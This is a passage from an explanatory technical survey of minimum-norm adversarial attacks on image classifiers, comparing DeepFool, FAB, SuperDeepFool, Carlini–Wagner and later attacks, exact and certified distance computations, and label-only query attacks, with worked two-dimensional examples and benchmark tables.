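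The true nearest boundary point is about (0.35, 0.59), only 0.690 away. DeepFool's perturbation is 30% too long, for two reasons:

- **Overshoot.** The perturbation goes past the boundary. Scaling it down to 88% of its length puts it exactly on the boundary, with a norm of 0.784.
- **Wrong direction.** DeepFool moved along the normal vector of its flat approximation, in the direction (1, 0.5). The boundary bends, and at the nearest point its normal vector has the direction (1, 1.69). This error accounts for the remaining difference between 0.784 and 0.690.

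A line search easily corrects overshoot by trying points between the original image and the perturbed one until it finds where the label changes. It needs only the classifier's outputs, not more gradients. It cannot correct the direction of the perturbation, because every point it tries lies on the same line.

### FAB: keep moving along the boundary

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed FAB to correct both errors. FAB also makes a flat approximation at the current image, but it finds two points on it: the closest to the current image, $P(x_i)$, and the closest to the original image, $P(x_0)$. Its next image is a weighted average of the two:

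$$x_{i+1} = (1-\alpha)\,P(x_i) + \alpha\,P(x_0)$$

The second point pulls the search back towards the original. Its weight $\alpha$ has to stay small because the flat approximation is reliable only near $x_i$, and the original may be much farther away. FAB sets $\alpha$ to the current image's distance from the flat surface, divided by the sum of that distance and the original's distance from the same surface. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it also caps $\alpha$ at 0.1. Both projections enforce the pixel limits exactly, while DeepFool ignores the limits during a step and clips the image afterwards.

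FAB also continues after the label has changed. It records the perturbed image, moves 10% of the way back towards the original, and linearises again. In the main experiments, it repeated this for 100 iterations, then ran a short line search on the best image it had found. It can also restart from random points near the original, which helps when the first attempt reaches a part of the boundary that is far from the original.

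In the two-dimensional example, FAB's first four steps give norms of 0.894, 0.784, 0.767 and 0.750. These figures exclude a small extra distance that FAB deliberately adds to each step. The second step removes almost all of the first step's overshoot, and the later steps move along the boundary towards the nearest point. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) proposes a similar attack, which reaches the boundary quickly and then reduces the perturbation while staying on it.

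Croce and Hein compared the mean L2 norms of perturbations on images that each network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The Carlini–Wagner attack in the table is one of the general optimisation methods.

| Network | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (L∞) | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
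| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, adversarial training (L∞) | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.12 |

On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, FAB's perturbations had a norm a quarter smaller than DeepFool's, with an average change of about 1.0 grey levels per channel instead of 1.3. FAB only matched the Carlini–Wagner attack's norm, but with ten restarts it took about 1,200 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 3,700 for Carlini–Wagner.

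The last row shows a much larger difference. Mądry and colleagues trained that MNIST network against L∞ perturbations. With an L2 budget of 2, DeepFool left it with 91.6% accuracy, Carlini–Wagner with 64.4% and PGD, even with 100 restarts, with 57.8%. FAB with 100 restarts left it with 0.2%. Nearly every image had an adversarial example within the budget, but the other three attacks each missed more than half of them. Researchers call this gradient masking, meaning that the gradients give an attack little useful guidance even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

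FAB's steps avoid one cause of gradient masking. If a network multiplies all its scores by a million, the score differences and their gradients grow by the same factor, which cancels when FAB divides one by the other. DeepFool's step has the same property. PGD usually follows the gradient of the training loss, and that gradient can round to zero when the scores are very large. On one CIFAR-10 network with an L∞ budget of 8/255, Croce and Hein found that PGD left 90.2% accuracy. Dividing the scores by a million and choosing a better step size reduced accuracy to 2.5%. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without either adjustment.

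PGD was slightly stronger than FAB in some comparisons. On a reduced version of ImageNet, with ten restarts for each attack, PGD left a lower average accuracy than FAB in L2 (31.8% against 33.2%) and in L∞ (26.9% against 27.8%). FAB's standard version takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, since each iteration needs the gradients of all the scores. For the full 1,000-class ImageNet, Croce and Hein suggest a version that targets one likely class at a time.

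### SuperDeepFool: correct the direction with a projection

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues correct DeepFool's direction by using the condition that the smallest perturbation is parallel to the normal vector where it ends. SuperDeepFool first runs DeepFool until the label changes, at a point $\tilde{x}$. It then computes the normal vector $w$ there and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along it:

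$$x = x_0 + \frac{(\tilde{x}-x_0)\cdot w}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

In the two-dimensional example, $\tilde{x}$ is (0.8, 0.4), where the gradient is (−1, −1.3). The projection gives

$$\frac{0.8 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 1.3}{1^2 + 1.3^2}\,(1,\ 1.3) = \frac{1.32}{2.69}\,(1,\ 1.3) \approx (0.49,\ 0.64)$$

The score there is about −0.22, so the label is still changed and the loop stops. If the projection had restored the original label, SuperDeepFool would have run DeepFool again from the new point. SuperDeepFool finishes with a line search.

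| Attack | Point reached | Norm | Norm after scaling back |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.894 | 0.784 |
| FAB, four steps | (0.62, 0.42) | 0.750 | 0.747 |
| SuperDeepFool | (0.49, 0.64) | 0.805 | 0.694 |
| True minimum | (0.35, 0.59) | 0.690 | 0.690 |

One projection brings the result to within 1% of the minimum. But before the line search, SuperDeepFool overshoots by more than FAB does. The projection improves the direction but does not place the image on the boundary.

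Repeating the projection many times would not solve this. Each projection multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of its angle to the normal vector, so a long series may line it up with the normal vector or may shrink it to nothing. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried several ways of mixing the two operations on a small CIFAR-10 network:

| Procedure | Median L2 | Gradients per image |
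|---|---|---|
| DeepFool alone | 0.15 | 14 |
| One DeepFool step, then one projection | 0.13 | 22 |
| One DeepFool step, then three projections | 0.14 | 26 |
| Three DeepFool steps, then one projection | 0.11 | 30 |
| DeepFool until the label changes, then one projection | 0.10 | 32 |

They chose the last procedure as the standard version. Their speculative explanation is that repeated projections can undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary. They prove that each operation converges on its own under certain conditions, but have no such proof for the combination.

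### Both errors occur in real networks

To look for overshoot, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues gradually scaled down DeepFool's perturbations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a ResNet-18 network. Most perturbations still fooled the network until they were down to about 90% of their original length. If they had ended on the boundary, even a slight reduction would have restored the original labels.

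The cosine of the angle between a perturbation and the boundary's normal vector measures the perturbation's direction. It would be 1 for the smallest perturbation. On LeNet, DeepFool already scored 0.89 and SuperDeepFool 0.92. On ResNet-18, the projection raised the cosine from 0.14 to 0.72, and on a larger network, WRN-28-10, from 0.21 to 0.80. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees, so DeepFool's perturbation was almost parallel to the boundary where it crossed. SuperDeepFool's 0.72 still corresponds to 44 degrees, so by this test many of its perturbations aren't the smallest possible either.

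The perturbations differ less in length than their cosines would imply. If the boundary were flat, a perturbation with a cosine of 0.21 to the normal vector would be nearly five times as long as the minimum. But on WRN-28-10, DeepFool's norm after a line search was less than twice SuperDeepFool's. The normal vector must therefore turn considerably between the points where the two attacks cross the boundary.

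Adding a line search to DeepFool separates the two errors. The norms below are for four CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally and three trained adversarially.

| Network | DeepFool | DeepFool with line search | SuperDeepFool with line search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WRN-28-10 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Adversarially trained A | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Adversarially trained B | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
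| Adversarially trained C | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

On the ordinary network, the line search removed 0.03 of the 0.10 gap between DeepFool and SuperDeepFool, so direction error accounted for more of the gap than overshoot. On network C, it removed 0.23 of the 0.32 gap, so overshoot accounted for more. The exact split on the ordinary network is uncertain because another experiment in the same paper reports a different DeepFool median, 0.26, on an ordinary WRN-28-10.

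### Attacks that use general optimisation

Carlini and Wagner treat the problem as a trade-off between the size of the perturbation and progress towards a target label:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p + c\,g(x+\delta)$$

The function $g$ is positive until the image has the target label and zero afterwards, and the weight $c$ sets how much the label matters relative to the perturbation's size. An ordinary gradient-based optimiser then adjusts the perturbation. This resembles the weighted sum of Szegedy and colleagues, but the training loss they had used as $g$ did worst in tests of seven versions of $g$ on 1,000 MNIST cases. The best version produced perturbations about a third as large.

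The version that Carlini and Wagner found most effective uses the gap between the target class's score and its strongest rival's, measured before the network turns scores into probabilities. The target's score changes almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example, so one value of $c$ can work along the whole route. Probabilities barely change near the original image and then change steeply. For one of the rejected functions, the average gradient was about 500,000 times larger at the adversarial example than at the original image, so a value of $c$ large enough to start the search was far too large near the end.

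Pixel limits need separate treatment. For each channel, the attack introduces an unrestricted variable $w_i$ and sets the channel's value to

$$\frac{\tanh(w_i)+1}{2}$$

This always lies between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can change $w_i$ freely without producing an invalid image.

The two-dimensional example shows why the attack has to search for $c$. Let size be the squared L2 norm, and let $g$ equal the score $f$ while $f$ is positive. With $c=0.5$, the best trade-off is at (0.25, 0.25), where the score is still 0.56 and the label hasn't changed. Once $c$ passes about 0.70, the best trade-off is the nearest boundary point, at a distance of 0.690. Increasing $c$ further doesn't change the solution in principle, but in practice it makes the optimiser favour reaching the new label over limiting the size at first, so it may end at a worse point.

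Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest weight that works. They try 20 values and run up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each, which takes up to 200,000 gradients per image. On MNIST, the perturbation from the smallest working weight was within 5% of the best they could find for 70% of cases, and within 30% for 98%.

Later attacks removed most of this computation. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) introduced DDN, which has no weight to search for. DDN uses gradients only to improve the perturbation's direction and adjusts its length separately, shortening it if the label has changed and lengthening it if not. The paper reports norms comparable to those of the best attacks of the time in far fewer iterations. FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack, extends DDN to other norms.

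ALMA, the augmented Lagrangian attack, keeps a weight on the label condition but adjusts it during a single search instead of running a new search for each value. DDN, FMN and ALMA all run for a number of iterations that the user chooses, whereas DeepFool and SuperDeepFool stop when they succeed. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cut ALMA from 1,000 iterations to 100 on one robust MNIST network, the median norm of its perturbations quadrupled.

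### How close the best attacks are

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran the widest comparison of these attacks on ImageNet. They used two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and the other trained adversarially against L2 perturbations. Every attack succeeded on at least 98.8% of the images.

| Attack | Year | Ordinary: median L2 | Ordinary: gradients | Adversarially trained: median L2 | Adversarially trained: gradients |
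|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 2015 | 0.31 | 23 | 1.36 | 34 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2016 | 0.21 | 82,667 | 1.17 | 52,000 |
| DDN | 2018 | 0.17 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 2019 | 0.10 | 900 | 0.81 | 900 |
| FMN | 2021 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| ALMA | 2021 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.85 | 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | 2023 | 0.09 | 37 | 0.80 | 49 |

SuperDeepFool's perturbation norm on the ordinary network is 71% smaller than DeepFool's, but FAB, FMN and ALMA had already achieved nearly all of that reduction. The norms of 0.09 and 0.10 are rounded, so the gap between them could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.02. On the adversarially trained network, SuperDeepFool and FAB differ by about 1%. SuperDeepFool's clear advantage is that it needs fewer gradients. It used 37 on the ordinary network, compared with 100 for ALMA and 900 for FAB.

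For 224 × 224 images, DeepFool's median perturbation of 0.31 corresponds to an average change of about 0.2 grey levels per channel, and SuperDeepFool's 0.09 corresponds to about 0.06. On the adversarially trained network, the average change falls from about 0.9 grey levels to 0.5.

The CIFAR-10 results follow the same pattern. The adversarially trained network here is a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18.

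| Attack | Ordinary WRN-28-10: median L2 | Gradients | Adversarially trained PreActResNet-18: median L2 | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | not reported | not reported |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 | 90,000 | not reported | not reported |
| DDN | 0.13 | 100 | 0.73 | 100 |
| FAB | 0.11 | 100 | 0.77 | 210 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 100 | 0.81 | 100 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.68 | 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 25 | 0.65 | 46 |

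On the small CIFAR-10 images, DeepFool's perturbation of 0.26 averages 1.2 grey levels, and SuperDeepFool's 0.09 averages 0.4. Results were similar for a vision transformer, a different type of network: 0.29 for DeepFool, 0.12 for ALMA and 0.10 for SuperDeepFool.

SuperDeepFool loses its lead on IBP, an MNIST network trained to make its robustness easier to verify. ALMA and SuperDeepFool both fooled it on every image, but ALMA's median norm was 1.26 and SuperDeepFool's was 1.37. ALMA needed 1,000 gradients for this 8% reduction, while SuperDeepFool needed 52. FMN's median was also lower than SuperDeepFool's, at 1.34, but it failed on 11% of the images, possibly including some of the hardest. The median was 1.46 for DDN, 3.34 for FAB and 5.31 for DeepFool. Carlini–Wagner succeeded on fewer than 5% of the images. ALMA also did better than SuperDeepFool on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10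 network (0.71 versus 0.73).

On an ordinary MNIST network, six attacks had median perturbation sizes between 1.34 and 1.37. SuperDeepFool and ALMA tied for the lowest median, but SuperDeepFool used 67 gradients and ALMA used 1,000.

Running times support the claim about speed. On the same hardware, attacking an ordinary WRN-28-10 took 0.48 seconds with SuperDeepFool, 1.42 with FMN, 1.54 with DDN, 1.71 with ALMA and 2.33 with FAB. Carlini–Wagner took almost 735 seconds, more than 1,500 times as long as SuperDeepFool.

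An L∞ version of SuperDeepFool beat other attacks on perturbation size by a wider margin. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, its median perturbations were 4.8 and 6.9 grey levels, compared with 6.1 and 8.9 for FMN and 7.9 and 11.0 for DeepFool. This evidence is weak because it covers only two networks, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues leave a fuller L∞ evaluation to future work.

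All of these comparisons come from SuperDeepFool's developers, who chose the settings for the competing attacks and gave no error bars for the norms. Settings can change a ranking. In their ImageNet test, Carlini–Wagner's norm was twice FAB's, but the two attacks tied on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Croce and Hein, who allowed Carlini–Wagner up to 40 weights with 10,000 steps each. The networks also differed, so the settings may not fully explain the difference in results. The gap between DeepFool and the best attacks is too large and consistent to depend on the settings, but the small gaps among the best attacks could depend on them.

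### How a loose attack can distort other findings

An attack that finds larger perturbations than necessary makes a network appear more robust than it is. The factor by which it overestimates robustness varies, which can make comparisons between networks invalid and change the conclusion of a study.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw this with the one-step attack when they continued training a CIFAR-10 network on its adversarial examples and measured the network's robustness as training went on. Robustness improved much more when measured with the one-step attack than with DeepFool. The one-step measurements also didn't show a loss of robustness at the start.

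DeepFool later caused the same kind of problem. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. With max-pooling, the median norm needed to change a label rose from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 with SuperDeepFool and from 0.19 to 0.23 with ALMA. Max-pooling made the network somewhat more robust, but most of the improvement measured with DeepFool came from the attack's error, which was larger with max-pooling. DeepFool's norm was 2.5 times SuperDeepFool's without max-pooling and 4.3 times with it.

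This affects research that uses DeepFool to measure distance. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) used it to track how far images were from the decision boundary during training. The paper tested several networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The average distance rose sharply after the first pass through the training data and then fell, even as the networks became more accurate. Adversarial training made the fall much smaller.

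Mickisch and colleagues recognise that DeepFool's distances are upper bounds. The low values at the end of training therefore show that the boundary was close by then. The higher values earlier in training may mean that the boundary was farther away, or that DeepFool overestimated the distance by more.

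## Checks on how close these attacks come to the true minimum

An attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so the true minimum could be well below the best results so far. To look for a smaller perturbation, researchers can run other attacks or search longer. On small networks, they can also compute the exact distance.

### Comparing attacks under the same rules

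In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 20 attacks in 102 implementations, because software libraries often have their own versions of the same attack. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 networks and a selection on four ImageNet networks. Seven of the nine networks had some defence. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both predictions and gradient computations. For fixed-budget attacks, they searched for the smallest perturbation budget at which the attack succeeded, so that every attack produced a distance for each image.

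The benchmark's optimality score compares these distances with a reference, which is the smallest distance that any of the attacks found for that image. Cinà and colleagues define the score with areas under curves of accuracy against budget. The area under such a curve is proportional to an average distance, so the score for one network simplifies to

$$\text{score} = \frac{\varepsilon_0 - D}{\varepsilon_0 - D^*}$$

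Here $D^*$ is the average reference distance over the images that the network classifies correctly, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest reference distance. $D$ is the average distance for the attack being scored, with failures and distances above $\varepsilon_0$ counted as $\varepsilon_0$. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 100%. The final score is the average of the scores across the networks.

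Suppose the reference distances for three images are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and an attack finds 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The averages are 0.3 and 0.4, so the score is 0.2/0.3, or 67%. If both distances for the third image were 3.0 instead, the attack would score 95%, even though its perturbations for the other two images would still be twice as long as necessary. A score of 93% therefore doesn't mean that an attack's perturbations are 7% too long.

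For L2, DDN ranked first on both datasets, with 92.9% on CIFAR-10. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, also scored 92.9% there, and FMN scored 90.8%. For L∞, a variant of APGD that targets several wrong classes in turn ranked first on both datasets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, so these scores show that a search over budgets can turn such an attack into a strong minimum-norm one. Two DeepFool implementations were among the worst L2 performers on CIFAR-10, with 40.6% and 32.3%.

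DDN's first place is surprising, because its perturbations were longer than FMN's in both of the ImageNet comparisons by Abdollahpoorrastam and colleagues. The two studies used different networks, settings and measures, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Software differences alone can reverse a ranking. On ImageNet with L2, APGD scored 95.9% in one library's version and 36.2% in the original code. Cinà and colleagues found that the two versions used different loss functions by default.

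No attack scored 100%, so even the best attacks missed some shorter perturbations that other attacks found. The reference is only an upper bound on the true minimum, because if every attack in the benchmark misses the nearest boundary point, the score won't show it. A benchmark without FAB could have had this problem on the MNIST network where DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and PGD each missed most of the adversarial examples.

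### Searching for longer

Running the same attack for more steps also tests how loose its bound is. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, ran this test on 42 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. They kept each pretrained encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features to recognise 100 ImageNet classes. For each classifier, they attacked the images it labelled correctly from a common set of 994.

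With an L∞ budget of 0.375 grey levels, increasing a PGD attack from 10 to 100 steps reduced the share of images that survived by a median of 9.75 percentage points. Both attacks tried two step sizes with five starts each. The largest fall was 27.7 points, for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and one of the smallest was 1.7 points, for a transformer of the same size trained without labels. The images behind these falls had adversarial perturbations within the budget that the 10-step attack missed.

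An L2 budget of 0.25 gave larger differences. ViT-B/16 kept its label on 60.1% of images after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200. In a separate run, increasing the steps from 200 to 500 lowered this share from 8.2% to 5.9%, so 200 steps were too few to find every successful attack. For 17 of the 42 encoders, the share fell by at least 20 percentage points between 10 and 200 steps.

The survival rate after 10 steps did not predict these losses. Its rank correlation with the later fall was −0.006, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Huang and colleagues use the term drift for how much 10 steps improved on a single step along the gradient, relative to the effect expected if the boundary were flat. Drift was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later fall.

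If the boundary were flat, one step would give the smallest perturbation and drift would be zero. On 600 images from six encoders, most of the improvement came from movement at right angles to the initial gradient. Short attacks are therefore least reliable where the flat approximation points in the wrong direction. SuperDeepFool tries to correct this same error.

Huang and colleagues counted an image as surviving if its correct class still scored higher than the class that came second on the original image. An image could therefore count as surviving even if the attack made a third class score highest, so the survival rates may be too high. But the falls in survival don't depend on comparing against only one class. When they ran a standard attack on 11 encoders and counted any wrong label as a success, increasing the steps from 10 to 100 lowered survival by 1.1 to 27.6 points.

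Four adversarially robust encoders lost no more accuracy when the attack ran for 200 steps instead of 10 at an L2 budget of 0.25. Their correct classes had much larger leads relative to the effect of a perturbation of that size, so the budget was probably too small to test them. At larger budgets, a short attack could still overestimate the smallest perturbation that fools them.

### Computing the exact distance

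Longer searches can only lower the upper bound. An exact solver finds the minimum itself by using the structure of networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once every ReLU's state (on or off) is fixed, the network's scores are linear functions of the pixels, and finding the nearest boundary point is easy. But $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ combinations of states, and an exact solver has to examine or rule out all of them.

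In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used the Reluplex solver to measure how far the Carlini–Wagner attack was from the minimum. Reluplex can either prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or produce one. They started from the attack's result and repeatedly narrowed the range of possible minimum distances until it was less than 0.001 wide, about a quarter of a grey level.

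Their MNIST network had three layers of 24 hidden units and 97% accuracy. They chose ten images and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the nine other digits, giving 90 cases. They repeated the test on an adversarially trained version of the network. The distances below are averages over the cases the solver finished.

| Network and norm | Cases finished | Attack | Exact minimum | Average improvement |
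|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

On the ordinary network, the attack changed the label with an average L∞ norm of 10.7 grey levels, compared with a true minimum of 9.7. These averages cover only the cases with exact results, and the unfinished cases may be different. Over all 90 cases, the attack's average norm was about 16 grey levels, so the exact results cover mostly images close to a decision boundary.

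Some errors were much larger than the average. Carlini and colleagues found many cases where the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. The attack had reached a point that small adjustments couldn't improve, although a shorter perturbation existed in another direction. When they first moved the image slightly towards the true minimum, the attack found it. Starting from random points nearby didn't help much, so repeated random starts may not fix this error.

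Combining attacks reduces the overestimate. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) compared exact distances with the best results from seven attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Together, the attacks overestimated the distance by an average of 2.04% to 4.65%. The errors were also predictable, since the attack distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the exact distances.

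Exact distances can also show whether a defence moves the boundary farther away or only makes it harder for attacks to find. Carlini and colleagues had exact L∞ minimums for 35 cases, both with and without adversarial training. The training raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, but it moved the boundary closer in seven of the 35 cases.

### Why exact methods do not scale

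Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given budget is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem efficiently, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Their proof builds a ReLU network that computes a logical formula, so finding an adversarial example means finding inputs that make the formula true. The result concerns the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for a particular trained network.

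According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), Reluplex could take a few hours to check one input even on a small network with 300 hidden units and only five input values.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* describes a solver that was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding minimum L∞ distances. The solver calculates the range of inputs that each ReLU could receive from any image within the budget. If that range lies entirely above or below zero, the ReLU's state can't change, and the solver treats it as linear. Only the other ReLUs need a yes-or-no variable.

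The number of unstable ReLUs affects the running time more than the size of the network does. Two MNIST networks in the paper had the same design, with 4,804 ReLUs each. The first was trained to make its robustness easy to prove. It had an average of 121 unstable ReLUs at an L∞ budget of 0.1, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. The second, with ordinary adversarial training, had 546 unstable ReLUs. The solver took 136 seconds per image on that network and couldn't finish some images within the limit of 20 minutes per image.

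The largest network in these tests had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver reached a definite answer for all but 0.31% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8 grey levels. But that network had also been trained to make proofs easier, and it misclassified 72.9% of the original images. The result is therefore little evidence that exact methods would work on an accurate network of the same size.

### Certified radii as lower bounds

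When the exact distance is out of reach, a verifier may still be able to prove that no adversarial example exists within some smaller distance. That distance is called a certified radius. As *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains, attacks give upper bounds on the minimum and verifiers give lower bounds:

$$\text{certified radius} \ \le\ \text{boundary distance} \ \le\ \text{norm of the attack's perturbation}$$

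One way to certify a radius is to bound how fast the scores can change. If the correct class leads by $f$, and its lead can fall by at most $K$ per unit of distance anywhere within radius $r$, the label can't change within that radius as long as $rK \le f$. The flat-boundary formula divides the lead by the size of the gradient at the image itself, but a certificate has to use the steepest gradient anywhere in the region, so it usually gives a smaller distance.

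In the earlier two-dimensional example, the lead was 1. The steepest gradient within a radius of 0.536 has a length of about 1.86, and 0.536 × 1.86 is about 1, so this method certifies a radius of 0.536. The distance must therefore be between 0.536 and SuperDeepFool's result of 0.694. The true distance, 0.690, is near the top of that range.

Real certificates can be looser. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* compared exact minimum distances with the radii certified by several methods on small MNIST networks. The best certified L∞ radius averaged less than half of the true minimum. The networks had not been specially trained to make certificates tighter.

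Training for provability narrows the gap. The table covers four MNIST networks of the 4,804-ReLU design, each trained this way at a different L∞ budget, and gives the share of test images that each network gets wrong, or could get wrong, within its budget.

| L∞ budget | Original images | PGD attack | Exact | Certified upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
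| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

PGD came closer than the certificate to the exact figure at every budget, but it failed more often as the budget grew. At a budget of 0.1, it failed to fool the network on about 11% of the correctly classified images that had an adversarial example within the budget. At 0.4, it failed on about 43% of them. PGD was much more likely to fail when an image's true distance was close to the budget, so many of these failures may mean that it would overestimate the distance only slightly.

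A third approach is to estimate the distance and prove a limit on the estimate's error. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) does this for L2. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) obtains such a limit by checking a grid of possible images. The grid must be fine enough that the leading class at each grid point can't lose its lead within half a cell. The smallest adversarial perturbation on the grid then overestimates the true minimum by at most half the distance across a cell. The number of grid points is the obstacle, because halving the spacing of a full grid over MNIST's 784 pixels multiplies that number by roughly $2^{784}$.

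In June 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* still described verifiers as either approximating the bounds or needing more computation to give a complete answer. The exact results above all come from MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, so they can't show how close SuperDeepFool's median of 0.09 on ImageNet is to the true minimum.

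## Query experiments: shrinking perturbations with only the model's label

A label-only attacker has no gradients, so it has to infer the direction of the nearest boundary from the model's labels. The best label-only attacks reach a median L2 norm below 1 on ImageNet, but they need thousands of queries, while SuperDeepFool reached a smaller norm with 37 gradients.

### The common loop

Most of the attacks below repeat a version of the same steps, which Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) describe in *CGBA*:

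1. **Start with a misclassified image.** An untargeted attack can add heavy random noise to the original image. A targeted attack usually starts from a photograph of the target class.
2. **Find the boundary by bisection.** The attacker queries the midpoint between the original and the misclassified image, keeps the half in which the label changes, and halves it again. Twenty queries narrow a gap of 100 to about 0.0001.
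3. **Estimate the normal vector.** The attacker adds small random noise to the boundary point many times and queries each noisy copy.
4. **Move.** The attacker uses the estimate to find a boundary point closer to the original, then returns to step 3.

The estimate in step 3 is a sum of the noise vectors $z_i$, with signs that depend on the labels:

$$\hat\eta = \frac{\sum_i \phi(x_b+z_i)\,z_i}{\left\|\sum_i \phi(x_b+z_i)\,z_i\right\|_2}$$

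Here $x_b$ is the boundary point, and $\phi$ is +1 if the noisy copy is misclassified and −1 if it isn't. Near a flat boundary, a copy is misclassified when its noise has a positive component along the normal vector. Multiplying the noise by $\phi$ makes that component positive in every term, so the normal components add up, while the components parallel to the boundary mostly cancel.

They cancel slowly. If $N$ is much smaller than the number of dimensions $n$, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal vector is about

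$$\sqrt{\frac{2N}{\pi n}}$$

After $N$ queries, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is $\sqrt{2N/\pi}$ times the typical cosine for a random direction. Thirty queries therefore increase the cosine by a factor of about 4.4, but on a 224 × 224 colour image it is only 0.011. An estimate within 60 degrees of the true direction would take about 79,000 queries.

Many attacks therefore restrict the noise to fewer dimensions. Reza and colleagues build the noise from smooth wave patterns, which reduces the 150,528 dimensions to 9,408. In their test on 100 images, this reduction gave a median norm of 5.3 after 1,000 queries, compared with 10.5 for a much milder reduction. Restricting the noise too far leaves larger perturbations after many queries. With about 1,000 dimensions, the median norm after 10,000 queries was 1.41 instead of 0.88.

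### From a random walk to a flat boundary

The Boundary Attack, which introduced the label-only setting, skips step 3. It tries random moves from the current boundary point and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original without restoring the correct label. This requires almost no assumptions about the boundary's shape, but *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes the search as blind and extremely inefficient in its use of queries.

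HopSkipJump (HSJA) steps from the boundary point along the estimated normal vector into the misclassified region, then bisects back towards the original image. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) summarises it as alternating between estimation and projection.

A two-dimensional slice shows how one such move shrinks the perturbation. The original image is at (0, 0) and the boundary is the line $y=3$, so the smallest possible perturbation has length 3. The current boundary point is (4, 3), which is 5 units from the original image. A HopSkipJump step of length 3 leads to (4, 6), and bisection back towards the original image then reaches the boundary at (2, 3), which reduces the distance to 3.61.

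The Tangent Attack chooses a better direction for this step. It places a hemisphere around the boundary point on the misclassified side and draws a line from the original image that just touches it. Of all the lines from the original image that meet the hemisphere, this one is closest to perpendicular to the boundary, so it crosses the boundary nearest to the original. With a radius of 3, it crosses at a distance of 3.13.

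qFool and GeoDA, in their untargeted versions, rely more heavily on flatness. They start from the original image, travel in the estimated normal direction and bisect along that line. If the boundary is flat and the estimate is exact, they reach the minimum of 3 in one move. If the estimate is 40 degrees off, the line meets the boundary at 3/cos 40°, or 3.92. GeoDA also calculates how to divide a fixed number of queries among its iterations.

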